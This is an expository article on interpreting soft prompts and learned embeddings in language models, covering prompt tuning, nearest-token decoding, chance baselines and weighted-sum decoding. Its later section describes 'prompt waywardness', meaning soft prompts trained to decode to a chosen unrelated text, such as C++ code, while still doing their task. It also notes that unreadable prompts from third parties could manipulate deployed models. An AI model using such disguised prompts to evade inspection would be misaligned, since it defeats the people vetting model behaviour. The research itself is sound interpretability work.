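# Interpreting soft prompts and learned embeddings in language models

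## What a soft prompt is, and why people want to read one

A soft prompt is a short sequence of trained vectors placed in a language model's input, where words would normally go. Training changes only these vectors, not the model's weights. A trained soft prompt can make the model sort news stories by topic or answer every question in Spanish. But the vectors don't match any words in the model's vocabulary, so nobody can tell what they make the model do by looking at them. Finding out what soft prompts do is a small branch of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

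### From text to internal states

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Each token in the vocabulary has a number, which the model uses to look up a row in a large table called the embedding matrix. That row is the token embedding, a list of *d* real numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. For the 8-billion-parameter model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens and *d* is 4,096, so the matrix holds about 524 million numbers.

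After the lookup, the model works only with vectors, which it passes through a stack of layers (32 in this Llama model). *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) describes what happens in each layer. An attention block lets each position take in a weighted mix of the vectors at other positions, and then a small network called a multi-layer perceptron transforms each position separately. The resulting vectors are the model's internal states, or activations. The token "bank" starts with the same embedding in every sentence, but after a few layers its internal state depends on the sentence, because attention has mixed in information from other words such as "river" or "loan". The model uses the last layer's state to compute the probability that each vocabulary token comes next.

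The layers after the lookup can process vectors that didn't come from the table. If someone feeds in 4,096 arbitrary numbers, the layers process them just as they would a word's vector and produce a prediction.

### Training the vectors

A written instruction, or hard prompt, amounts to a choice of rows from the embedding matrix. Prompt tuning drops the restriction to those rows. In the version that Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, introduced, the soft prompt is a matrix *P* with *L* rows and *d* columns, one row for each position it fills. The procedure stacks *P* on top of the embedded input *X* and runs the frozen model on the result. It then measures how little probability the model gave to the correct output *y*, and traces that error back through all the layers to find how each number in *P* should move. Only *P* moves.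 Over a set of training examples, the aim is to

minimise over *P* the sum of −log p(*y* | [*P*; *X*]),

where the logarithm turns a low probability for the right answer into a large penalty.

Lester and colleagues tried initialising the soft prompt with random numbers, the embeddings of common vocabulary tokens, and the embeddings of the task's answer labels. This choice matters a good deal for anyone who later tries to read the trained prompt.

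Soft prompts are very small. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained soft prompts of 20 vectors on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, so each prompt has 81,920 trained values, about 0.001% of the model's parameter count. At two bytes per value, a prompt takes up about 160 kilobytes.

A soft prompt can take more values than a hard prompt of the same length. Any hard prompt can be written as a soft prompt by setting each row of *P* to the matching token embedding, but most soft prompts correspond to no hard prompt. With 128,000 tokens there are roughly 10^102 hard prompts of length 20, which is far too many to search but still finite, whereas soft prompts vary continuously. Petrov and colleagues tested whether a model can use this extra freedom on LLaMA-7B, an earlier model with 32,000 tokens. Starting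 the model from each token in turn gave 24,426 different continuations. By adjusting one free vector in the same position, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences, and they did not claim to have found them all.

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) proposed a closely related method, prefix tuning, at about the same time as prompt tuning. Prefix tuning trains vectors at every layer, and these replace what the model would have computed at those positions. With one vector per layer at each of 20 positions, a prefix for the 32-layer Llama model has about 2.6 million trained values. Prompt tuning trains vectors only at the input, and the frozen layers compute everything above them. The literature often mentions the two methods together, but interpreting trained vectors by comparing them with token embeddings makes sense for input-level vectors and not obviously for vectors at other layers.

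Li and Liang had tried training vectors at the input layer alone. On a task of turning restaurant data into sentences, with a GPT-2 model of 345 million parameters, ten input vectors scored 62.2 on BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference texts), while full prefix tuning scored 69.7. They concluded that the input layer was not expressive enough. Lester and colleagues found that the result depended on the size of the model. They compared prompt tuning with ordinary fine-tuning of every weight on five sizes of T5, a family of Google models, using SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Prompt tuning did much worse than fine-tuning on the small models, but at 11 billion parameters it matched even a stronger fine-tuning baseline that trained on all the tasks jointly.

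That result is from 2021 and covers one family of models, and its scores come from the same development sets used to decide when to stop training. Still, it showed that a few input vectors could be a serious alternative to retraining a model. At the largest model size, the starting point hardly mattered, and prompts that started as random vectors did about as well as those that started as embeddings of real words. If very different starting points lead to equally good prompts, then more than one set of vectors can perform well, and what a reader finds in the vectors may partly reflect their starting values.

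### Near a word, or far from all of them

Calling a trained vector close to a word requires a measure of closeness. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it grows when they point the same way and when either is long. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, so it depends only on direction. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points.

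The measures can disagree about which token is nearest. If a trained vector is at (2, 0) and three tokens are at (2, 1), (4, 0) and (5, 5), each measure gives a different answer. The token at (2, 1) is nearest by Euclidean distance, at one unit away. The token at (4, 0) has the highest cosine similarity because it points in exactly the same direction, and the one at (5, 5) has the largest dot product, mainly because its vector is long. Some token is always nearest, so its cosine means little without a baseline for chance matches. In 4,096 dimensions, cosines between random directions are usually within a few hundredths of zero, but the best match among 128,000 random candidates would still reach about 0.07.

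People who work on soft prompts often describe the trained vectors as lying "off the manifold" of the vocabulary or of natural language. A manifold is, roughly, a smooth surface with the same number of dimensions everywhere. The vocabulary is a finite set of points, so it isn't strictly a manifold, but its points could still look like a sample from one. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested this on four open models, including GPT-2 and Mistral7B. They drew a ball around each token and counted how many other tokens fell inside as the ball grew. On a gently curved surface, the count should rise at a steady rate that reflects the dimension, but around many tokens the rate changed abruptly. The test rejected the manifold hypothesis in all four models, at least for surfaces without very sharp bends. So "off the vocabulary manifold" is a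 figure of speech that can stand for either of two claims.

One is about the input, where the trained vector is not close to any token embedding. "Off-vocabulary" is a plainer name for this. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, report that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space distinct from those that hold natural language, and they warn that comparing the two directly may mislead. However, this is probably not a fixed property of soft prompts. Sedov, Kadamba and Hachalli Karanam (2024), in *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control*, trained 20 vectors on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and varied the initialisation and the learning rate. Some settings left the vectors among the token embeddings and others left them far outside. The prompts all reached the same final quality, although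 the distant ones took longer. Their evidence is mostly two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances, but it fits what Lester and colleagues saw at the largest scale.

The other claim is that the prompt produces internal states in later layers that are unlike those natural text produces. This could be false even if an input vector is unlike any word, because the layers might map that vector to ordinary states.

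In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict coin flips, using coins of every possible bias. They then looked for a six-position prefix that would prepare the network for a coin with a bias of 0.2. They tried all 64 hard prefixes, meaning every sequence of six real flips, and six trained vectors did better than the best of them. After six flips with one head, an ideal predictor gives the next head a probability of 0.25, and after six with none, 0.125. In both cases it is still ready to change its estimate as more flips come in. The trained vectors put the network into states that no six flips could produce, and its later predictions did not break down. The networks had a single layer and were not trained on language, so this result shows what is possible, not what large models usually do.

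*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a preliminary research post, measured this effect in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google language model. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations on natural text from a dictionary of simpler features. Activations that it reconstructs poorly are probably unlike those natural text produces. For a four-vector prompt that made the model concise, the reconstruction error in a middle layer was about 50 times the error for random tokens. When the vectors were trained inside short sentence frames instead of in front of the user's message, the error dropped back towards normal. Neither prompt corresponded to any vocabulary token, so a mismatch with the vocabulary cannot by itself explain the strange internal states. The experiments covered only one model and a handful of prompts, and reconstruction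 error is an indirect measure, but the results are reason enough to treat a mismatch with the vocabulary and strange internal states as separate claims.

### What a reading would be good for

The most practical reason to read a soft prompt is to catch one that has learned the wrong thing. Lester and colleagues hoped that freezing the model would make this less likely, since a small prompt has less capacity to memorise accidental cues than a fully retrained model. Their results gave this some support. After training on Wikipedia questions, a soft prompt beat full fine-tuning by 12.5 points on textbook questions, though it did slightly worse on two of the other five test sets.

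Soft prompts can learn shortcuts from flaws in their training data. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) trained ten prompts on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. In SNLI, certain words are known to appear more often with certain labels. When the researchers had the model describe the features each prompt relied on, those words appeared more often than they did for untrained prompts. The model also tended to over-predict the label associated with a word when the description contained that word, while the average bias was near zero when descriptions lacked such words. This correlation doesn't show that the description captured the cause of the bias, but a developer who looked only at the accuracy score would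 not have seen the problem at all.

A second reason to read a soft prompt is to check one that came from someone else. A soft prompt is a file that works with any copy of the model it was trained on, and its supplier could misstate its purpose. Bailey and colleagues argue that unreadable prompts could therefore expose deployed models to malicious manipulation. The recipient can test the prompt, but only on inputs that somebody thinks to try.

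A soft prompt is also hard to move to another model, because its 81,920 numbers mean something only in relation to the network they were trained against. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model uses vectors of 8,192 numbers, so a prompt from the 8-billion-parameter model does not fit. Equal size would not help much. Robinson and colleagues found marked differences in the layout of the token embeddings between Llemma7B and Mistral7B, two models with identical vocabularies. An English sentence, by contrast, works as input to any of these models.

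Sometimes people train a soft prompt in order to read it. Training data can teach a behaviour that nobody has put into words, and the prompt is then a compressed record of what the examples had in common. Kongsomjit and colleagues start from this idea and ask whether a model can learn to translate the hidden procedure into language. The same question comes up for neologism tokens, which are new vocabulary items whose embeddings are the only parameters trained.

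How complete a reading must be depends on its use. For debugging a prompt, even one correct observation about a shortcut is useful. Moving the prompt to another model requires a description complete enough to use in place of the prompt. Vetting a stranger's file requires some assurance that the description omits nothing important, which is much harder to get.

The simplest way to read a soft prompt is to look up the vocabulary token closest to each trained vector. But a prompt can do its task well while its nearest tokens spell out text that is unrelated to the task or even contradicts it, which researchers call waywardness. Understanding how this can happen requires following a learned vector through the model's layers. Other methods avoid the lookup, for example by having a model describe the finished prompt in sentences or by changing the training so that the prompt comes out readable.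 Any description they produce needs to be tested against what the prompt actually does. These tests are needed before one can ask what carries over to newly added words, and how much a reading of a learned embedding can establish.

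## Decoding a learned vector to its nearest words

Nearest-token projection replaces each vector in a soft prompt with the vocabulary token whose embedding is closest to it. The lookup needs only the prompt and the embedding matrix, so it takes seconds even for a prompt of 100 vectors. It always returns a list of words, but it is hard to tell whether those words have anything to do with what the prompt does.

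### How the lookup works

Many language models have two embedding matrices. The input matrix supplies the vectors that enter the first layer. The model uses the output matrix to score possible next tokens, taking the dot product of its final state with each row. Some models use one matrix for both. Where the two differ, a trained vector can have different neighbours in each. The input matrix is the sensible choice for a soft prompt because soft prompt vectors enter the model at the same point as input embeddings.

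Decoding also requires a measure of closeness, and researchers haven't settled on one. Lester and colleagues used cosine similarity. In *Is Continuous Prompt a Combination of Discrete Prompts?* (2023), Ju, Zheng and colleagues used Euclidean distance. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) used the dot product and showed that a prompt can do its task while decoding to unrelated text.

Once the matrix and the measure are chosen, the procedure ranks the whole vocabulary for each position in the prompt and keeps the top *k* tokens, often five. A careful decoding also includes each token's similarity and embedding length, along with the length of the trained vector. The tokens alone don't show whether a match has a cosine of 0.9 or 0.09.

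The three measures can each pick a different token, and the recorded lengths help show how well each token would replace the trained vector. Suppose a trained vector *p* is at (1.2, 0.5), with length 1.3, and the vocabulary has three tokens.

| Token | Embedding | Length | Distance from *p* | Dot product with *p* | Cosine with *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.20 | 0.923 |
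| B | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 3.08 | 5.10 | 0.925 |
| C | (0.24, 0.10) | 0.26 | 1.04 | 0.34 | 1.000 |

A is nearest to *p* by Euclidean distance, B by dot product and C by cosine similarity. C has a cosine similarity of 1 with *p* but is only a fifth as long, so replacing *p* with C would still change the model's input.

The dot product also makes it impossible for some tokens to rank first. For any trained vector, a token D at (2, 1.5), halfway between A and B, would score the average of A's and B's scores, so it could never exceed both. Even if the trained vector is D's own embedding, the lookup returns B, which scores 10.5 against D's 6.25. In any number of dimensions, the same thing happens to a token that lies inside the region the other tokens enclose (their convex hull), and short embeddings near the middle of the vocabulary are the most likely to be there. Under Euclidean distance, every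 token's embedding decodes to that token as long as no two tokens share an embedding.

*Prompt Waywardness* points out that generative language models commonly use the dot product in their final layer, which is a reason to prefer it for reading outputs. But at the input, the model never compares a soft-prompt vector with the embedding matrix, so none of the three measures corresponds to a step the network carries out.

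### When a match is better than chance

Two vectors with a cosine of 0.3 are about 73 degrees apart, but this can still be a meaningful match if chance matches typically have lower cosines.

Take a fixed vector and a random direction in *d* dimensions. The cosine between them averages zero, and its typical size is 1/√*d*. With *V* random directions to choose from, the best of them will do a good deal better than the typical one, by a factor of roughly √(2 ln *V*). So

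best cosine by chance ≈ √(2 ln *V* / *d*).

Doubling the vocabulary hardly changes the result because of the logarithm, whereas cutting the number of dimensions to a quarter doubles it. The formula gives slightly high values for vocabularies of realistic size, and the standard correction lowers them by a bit under a tenth. The figures below are rough calculations and don't come from any of the papers. The sizes for BERT-base, an older Google model, come from Ju and colleagues, and those for Gemma 3 4B are the ones usually quoted for that model.

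| Model | Tokens (*V*) | Dimensions (*d*) | Formula | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 30,522 | 768 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,000 | 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 2,560 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

In *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, the four closest tokens to a prompt that made Gemma 3 4B concise were "London" and one word or fragment each of Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all with cosines of about 0.09. The nearest tokens to a random direction would be just as close. Chance also predicts the near-tie, since the four highest cosines among 262,000 random candidates should fall within about 0.01 of one another. The post took the similar cosines as a sign that none of the tokens carried the meaning, and the calculation supports that.

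The formula assumes that embeddings point in random directions, but real ones do not. Ju and colleagues note that vectors in pretrained language models tend to lie in a narrow cone. If every token embedding has a cosine of 0.3 with some common direction and is otherwise random, two unrelated tokens have an average cosine of about 0.09 instead of 0. Chance matches would also be higher if embeddings varied mostly along a few hundred directions, because the effective *d* would be smaller. Both effects usually raise the true chance level above the formula's value, so a cosine at or below that value is good evidence of no match, but one somewhat above it may still be weak evidence of a match.

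A better baseline is to run the lookup on vectors that are unrelated to the task but have the same mean and spread as the real embeddings. If their best cosines are around 0.2, a trained vector's best cosine must be clearly higher.

### Tokens that are close to everything

Crowded embeddings cause a second problem, which is that a few tokens, called hubs, turn up as neighbours of almost any vector. Which tokens become hubs depends on the measure used to compare vectors.

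For Euclidean distance, the reason is visible in the formula for the squared distance between a trained vector *p* and a token embedding *e*:

‖*p* − *e*‖² = ‖*p*‖² − 2(*p* · *e*) + ‖*e*‖².

The first term is the same for every token. In thousands of dimensions, the dot product is often close to zero for most tokens, so the last term determines which is nearest, and the lookup returns the token with the shortest embedding. Suppose *p* has length 1. A related token, also of length 1 and with a cosine of 0.3, is at a squared distance of 1.4. An unrelated token of length 0.5, at right angles to *p*, is at 1.25, so the lookup returns it instead of the related one.

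The dot product favours tokens with long embeddings. Cosine similarity ignores length, but whenever the trained vector leans towards the common direction of the token embeddings, it favours tokens near that direction.

Some odd tokens are good candidates for hubs. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Cooper and Watkins found a set of anomalous tokens, including the string in the post's title, that triggered a previously undocumented failure in GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Many of them also made GPT-3 give varying answers at a setting where its output should have been fixed. Training rarely updates the embeddings of tokens that hardly ever occur in the training text, so these embeddings may stay near the middle of the cloud, where they started. A token there is moderately close to all the others. If such a token appears in a decoding, its position in the embedding space is a more likely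 explanation than anything the prompt has learned.

Ordinary words can behave similarly. Ju and colleagues list the five nearest tokens for each of three vectors that they trained to classify sentences from film reviews, and "the" and "of" are on all three lists. For a second film-review dataset, "was" ranked first for all three vectors. Hubs can't fully explain this, because the same lookup on the same model gave "National", "2005" and "2004" each time for vectors trained to sort news stories, and these tokens seem loosely related to news. One way to separate the two effects is to count how often each token appears among the neighbours of unrelated vectors and discount the ones that appear constantly. Subtracting the average embedding from every vector before computing cosines also helps, since it removes the direction they share.

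An unusually long trained vector is another warning sign. The distance between two vectors is at least the difference between their lengths, so if a trained vector is ten times as long as the longest token embedding, it is far from every token, whatever the cosines are. For example, a vector equal to ten times the embedding of "brief" has a cosine of exactly 1 with "brief", but the word might have a very different effect from the vector. Training can stretch a vector in this way unless something limits its length, so the length of a neologism token's embedding is worth checking too.

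### What Lester and colleagues found

Lester and colleagues looked up the five nearest tokens, by cosine, for each vector in their trained T5 prompts. Each vector's neighbours tended to be close in meaning. One vector's neighbours were five forms of the word "technology", and another's were "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors drawn from the embedding space had no such clusters around them. The researchers concluded that the prompts were learning "word-like" representations.

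Lester and colleagues also found class labels among the nearest neighbours of the learned vectors. When they initialised a vector with the embedding of a class label, that label was often still among its neighbours after training. The labels also appeared when prompts started from random numbers or common words, but as neighbours of several vectors at once. They suggest that a prompt stores the expected outputs for reference, and that starting from the labels makes this easier and keeps each label in a single place.

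In prompts of 100 vectors, several positions often had the same neighbours. The prompt may have had more capacity than it needed. The vectors may also lack the sequential structure of a sentence, which would make it hard to tie a piece of information to one position during training.

In prompts trained on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, "science", "technology" and "engineering" were often among the nearest words. About 20% of BoolQ's questions are in a category called Nature/Science, so one role of the prompt might be to prime the model for a subject area. But the decoded words, read in order, didn't form anything like an instruction, and Lester and colleagues write that the prompts taken as sequences "show little interpretability".

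All of this takes up less than a page of their paper. They give examples but no counts, so it isn't clear what share of the vectors had tight clusters, or how much more often the science words appeared for BoolQ than for other tasks. They say the BoolQ observation needs more investigation.

### Words left over from the start

There is a less interesting explanation for much of this, which is that the lookup recovers the words that training started from.

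In their default setup, Lester and colleagues initialised one vector with each class label and the rest with embeddings sampled from the 5,000 most common tokens. BoolQ has two classes, so in a prompt of 100 vectors, 98 would have started as embeddings of common tokens. A vector that started as the embedding of "Technology" and didn't move far would have various forms of "technology" as its nearest neighbours, whatever the task. The comparison with random vectors doesn't rule this out, because random vectors didn't start at a word. The right comparison is between the trained prompt and the same prompt before training, but the paper doesn't report it. If a tenth of the starting words had been about science, we would learn nothing about BoolQ from finding a tenth afterwards.

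Another of their tasks, the reading task ReCoRD, has no fixed classes, so the researchers initialised its prompts with "commonsense", "reasoning", "reading" and "comprehension". If those words persisted as the class labels did, decoding the trained prompt would produce a fair description of the task. This could mislead readers, because the description would come from the words the researchers chose for initialisation.

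This objection does not apply to one of the findings. Some vectors started with random entries, drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, and had no connection to any word. The class labels still turned up as their neighbours after training, so training must have moved those vectors towards the labels.

More recent evidence suggests that a vector's nearest word is often left over from its initialisation. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, trained prompts of 256 vectors to make a model imitate a version of itself further trained with reinforcement learning on maths, code or similar tasks. Each vector started as the embedding of a sampled vocabulary token. Across six models, 84% to 100% of the vectors still had their starting token as the nearest word after training. In five of the six models, the vectors had nevertheless turned far from their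 starting embeddings, with a median cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.34, or an angle of 70 to 76 degrees.

Those cosines are several times larger than chance would produce in a model with a few thousand dimensions, so the matches are real. But the decoded text is still mostly a list of words that the researchers drew at random before training, so a meaningful reading requires more than above-chance cosines.

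A learned vector can move far from its starting embedding and still have the starting token as its nearest word. Suppose training adds to the starting embedding a perpendicular vector three times as long. The cosine with the starting token drops to 1/√10, or about 0.32, but the cosine with an unrelated token will reach perhaps 0.1. The starting token therefore remains the nearest word unless training pushes the vector towards some other particular word. The vector in this example also becomes about 3.2 times as long, and detecting that change requires a record of lengths as well as a list of nearest words.

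The sixth model, GPT-OSS, is an even clearer case because its vectors barely changed direction during training, with a cosine of 0.999 to where they began. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between the model's next-token probabilities and those of the version it was imitating. The untrained vectors closed 2% of the gap, and the trained ones closed 86.8%. Almost the whole effect of the prompt therefore came from a change that the nearest-word lookup can't detect.

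Subtracting the starting vectors and looking only at the changes still has limits. When Zhang and colleagues did this, they found that the changes at the 256 positions had an effective rank of between 44 and 157, meaning that they used roughly that many independent directions. Shuffled and random controls used more, so the positions moved in partly shared ways. Even a highly structured change needn't point toward a word, and a lookup that takes one position at a time can't detect a pattern spread over many of them. Ramati and colleagues similarly criticise projection for interpreting each prompt token individually.

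Researchers can guard against words left over from initialisation fairly easily. They can decode the prompt before and after training, train from several starting points and keep only the words that recur, or start from a token with no content. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It (2026)* trained one to three vectors to help a vision-language model find objects in images, initialising each with the embedding of a single space. This beat the untrained model on all eight datasets where scores were high enough to compare, and it was the best of the starting points tried on five of them. Results varied by 20% to 28% between runs, so the ranking is uncertain, but starting from a space doesn't seem to have hurt performance. Any content word near such a vector can't be left over from initialisation. However, if the vectors behave as they did for Zhang and colleagues, the nearest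 token may be the space itself.

### Far from every word

A learned vector can be more than 70 degrees away from every word in the vocabulary and still be closest to the word it started from. Bailey and colleagues' finding that soft prompts lie apart from natural language is therefore compatible with prompts keeping their starting words as nearest neighbours.

*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts (2025)* partly explains why trained vectors end up so far from words. The space is so large that token embeddings are sparse in it, and a vector that moves away from one token is unlikely to end up close to another. The paper describes the nearest tokens to soft prompts as gibberish. It also reports that all of the performance gain disappears when these tokens replace the trained vectors in the model's input, which means the tokens don't preserve whatever made the prompt work, even for the model.

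That result shows that a single word can't fully explain a vector in those prompts, but it doesn't show whether several words together could.

### Several words per vector

Ju and colleagues treated each trained vector as a weighted sum of many token embeddings. A hard prompt is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. They used P-tuning, a variant of prompt tuning that places trained vectors at chosen points in the input. Each prompt had three vectors, trained with BERT-base frozen, usually on 100 examples per class.

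It is almost trivial that a learned vector can be written as a weighted sum of token embeddings. BERT-base has 30,522 token embeddings of 768 numbers each. If 768 of them are linearly independent, any vector of that length can be written as a weighted sum of the embeddings in infinitely many ways. Ju and colleagues use this argument to support what they call the Combination Hypothesis. But the argument applies equally to a vector of random numbers, so it offers no evidence that trained vectors are made of words. The important question is how to choose one of the infinitely many sums.

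Their method looks for weights *r* that minimise

dist(*r*E, *p*) + γ × Σ *r*ₑ KL(output with *p*, output with *e*),

where E is the embedding matrix, *p* is the trained vector and the sum runs over tokens *e*, averaged over the task's inputs. The first term keeps the weighted sum close to the trained vector. For the second, the method puts each token on its own in the place of *p* and compares the model's output probabilities with those that *p* produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, so a token that makes the model behave very differently from *p* gets a low weight. The factor γ, set at 0.09, balances the two terms. The weights have to be positive, a penalty pushes most of them towards zero, and only the 1,500 tokens that are most frequent in the task's data can take part.

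The researchers then replaced the trained vectors with the weighted sums and measured the model's accuracy on four classification tasks: SST-2 and IMDB (film reviews), Amazon (product reviews) and AGNews (news stories).

| Task | Trained prompt | Nearest token | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 78.4% | 49.9% | 75.2% |
| IMDB | 71.5% | 50.1% | 66.8% |
| Amazon | 78.1% | 50.1% | 69.7% |
| AGNews | 86.5% | 49.6% | 74.2% |

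The nearest tokens did no better than guessing on the three two-class review tasks. The weighted sums came within about 3 to 12 points of the original prompts.

Most of this large improvement probably comes from the second term, which directly rewards tokens that imitate the prompt's effect on the output. A better match to the vectors probably contributes little, since the squared distance from the trained vector to the weighted sum was only 4% to 11% smaller than to the single nearest token. The method therefore seems more like a search for words with a similar effect than a way of reading what is in a vector.

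A test with known answers supports the same conclusion. Ju and colleagues wrote three hard prompts of three words each and ran their method on those embeddings as if they were trained vectors. Six of the nine words got more than 20% of the weight. "Exactly" got 0.9% and "drama" 4.5%, while their near-synonyms "completely" and "film" each got over 20%. "Cat" got 1.3%, and the rest of its weight went to a jumble of other words. The researchers suggest that "cat" doesn't help with film reviews, so the second term gave no useful signal. But the vector was the embedding of "cat" itself, so a plain nearest-token lookup would have identified it and the other eight words correctly.

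On trained prompts, the words with the highest weights are easier to interpret than the nearest tokens, at least for reviews. For the review dataset SST-2, they include "drama", "quality" and "seem", while the nearest tokens are "the", "of" and "his". For AGNews, they include "Free", "than" and "toward", which Ju and colleagues concede are hard to relate to the task.

They also tested whether the top five words carry most of the information. They kept only those five embeddings for each vector and trained new weights for them on the task, which gave accuracies of 70% to 79%. The five nearest tokens gave 54% to 72%, and five random tokens gave 57% to 72%. On SST-2 and AGNews, the random tokens did better than the nearest ones. Because the weights were new, these scores show how useful the words are for building a prompt, but not that the original prompt was made from them.

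"Taste" also came up for SST-2, which is odd for a dataset of film reviews. The researchers suspected that the prompt had learned a shortcut, so they added "The food tastes delicious" to negative reviews and "The food tastes unpalatable" to positive ones. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 52.3%, and from 86.9% to 2.5% for a prompt trained on the full dataset. The prompt therefore makes the model respond to praise and blame of any kind, not only of films. But adding a sentence with the opposite sentiment might confuse many sentiment classifiers, and all the added sentences were built from the decoded words. A comparison with sentences that avoided those words would have shown whether the decoded words had more effect than others.

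The weights found for BERT-base can also be used to move a prompt to another model, by multiplying that model's embeddings of the same words. This works even if the two models' vectors differ in size, and it requires no training on the new model. On AGNews, prompts transferred to three other models scored 69% to 76%, compared with 44% to 56% for the nearest tokens and 83% to 87% for prompts trained directly on those models. But on SST-2, an automatically generated prompt in ordinary text scored higher than the transferred prompt on all three models.

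Ju and colleagues experimented only with BERT and RoBERTa, and didn't test prompt tuning as Lester and colleagues define it. Ju and colleagues describe their sums as approximations to the most likely combination, because the step from a set of words to a single vector can't be reversed. They also expect the right combination to be much harder to find because embeddings crowd into a cone, and recommend that later methods account for the length of token vectors and their neighbourhoods.

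## Prompts that work while decoding to unrelated text

When the nearest tokens to a soft prompt make no sense, readers can see that the lookup has failed. A clear English sentence is more dangerous because they tend to believe it. *Prompt Waywardness* showed that such a sentence can be entirely wrong about what the prompt does. The researchers picked a text in advance, such as the instructions for a different task or a line of code, then trained a soft prompt that decoded to that text and still did its own task almost as well as an ordinary soft prompt.

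### The waywardness hypothesis

The researchers framed their claim as a hypothesis about every possible text. For any prompt length *L*, model and dataset, there is a small number Δ such that, for any text *t* of *L* tokens, some soft prompt *p* meets two conditions:

1. |loss(*p*) − loss(*p*\*)| < Δ
2. nearest(*p*) = *t*

Here *p*\* is the best soft prompt of length *L*, both losses are measured on test data, and nearest(*p*) is the text that nearest-token projection returns for *p*. So for any chosen text, there should be a soft prompt that decodes to it and does the task nearly as well as *p*\*. The text may describe another task or even contradict the real one.

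Δ can depend on the length, the model and the dataset, but the same Δ has to work for every text. There are only finitely many texts of a given length, so if each has at least one soft prompt that decodes to it, some Δ is large enough for all of them. The hypothesis is only interesting if Δ is small, and finding out how small it is takes experiments.

### Training towards a chosen text

To find these prompts, the researchers added a second term to the usual training objective:

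total loss = task loss(*p*) + γ × ‖*p* − E(*t*)‖² / *L*,

where E(*t*) stands for the token embeddings of the chosen text. The second term is the average squared distance between each trained vector and the token it should decode to, and γ sets the price of moving away. In most experiments γ was 0.01. At that price, moving every vector one unit from its token adds 0.01 to the loss, so training makes the move if it improves the task loss by more than that. Raising the probability of the right answer from 0.90 to 0.91 would be enough.

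Each prompt started exactly at the embeddings of the chosen text. For comparison, the researchers trained a free prompt with the same length and starting point but with γ set to zero.

The main experiments used OpenAI's 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large and five classification datasets. SST-2 and SST-5 contain sentences from film reviews, labeled with two and five levels of sentiment, respectively. AGNews has news stories on four topics, Subj has subjective and objective sentences, and TREC has questions grouped by which of six kinds of answer they call for.

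Of the 62 chosen texts, 32 were instructions for unrelated tasks, taken from Natural-Instructions, and 30 were random passages from the Pile, a large corpus of text. The researchers picked passages that shared few or no words with the real task definitions. With three random seeds for each combination, this came to 930 runs.

They measured success by word overlap between the decoded text and the chosen text, using an F1 score that penalises both missing and extra words and ignores punctuation and articles. One wrong word in a 14-word text gives a score of about 93%.

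| Dataset | Accuracy, free prompt | Accuracy, pulled towards text | Relative loss | Overlap with chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| AGNews | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subj | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| TREC | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

On four of the five datasets, the prompts reproduced at least 94% of the chosen text and lost at most 2% of their accuracy. TREC was the exception, with an overlap of 86%. The researchers suggest that effective prompts for TREC are harder to learn in the first place.

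In experiments on SST-2 and AGNews that varied γ between 0 and 0.03, a higher γ brought the decoded text closer to the chosen text but lowered accuracy. Overlap could get close to 100% while accuracy fell by less than 1%.

Prompt length mattered more. On AGNews, prompts of four vectors matched less than 60% of the chosen text, probably because four vectors are too few to satisfy both terms of the objective. With 14 or more vectors, the overlap was nearly complete and accuracy fell only slightly. Very short prompts may therefore be harder to disguise, at least in a model of this size.

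Larger models lost less performance when their prompts were made to decode to unrelated text. On SST-2, the relative loss was 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), 0.5% to 0.7% in the two middle sizes, and 0.2% in the largest (1.5 billion). This is weak evidence for a general trend, because the difference is only about one percentage point on a single dataset. The larger models also have both more layers and longer vectors, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

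### A sentiment prompt that decodes to code

One of the texts from the Pile is a C++ function called "clamp", which keeps a whole number between a minimum and a maximum. A soft prompt trained on SST-5 decoded to this function exactly, and GPT-2 Large graded 50.5% of the sentences correctly with that prompt. Guessing among the five grades would give about 20%, and free prompts averaged 50.3%. Someone who saw only the decoded text would conclude that the prompt was related to programming.

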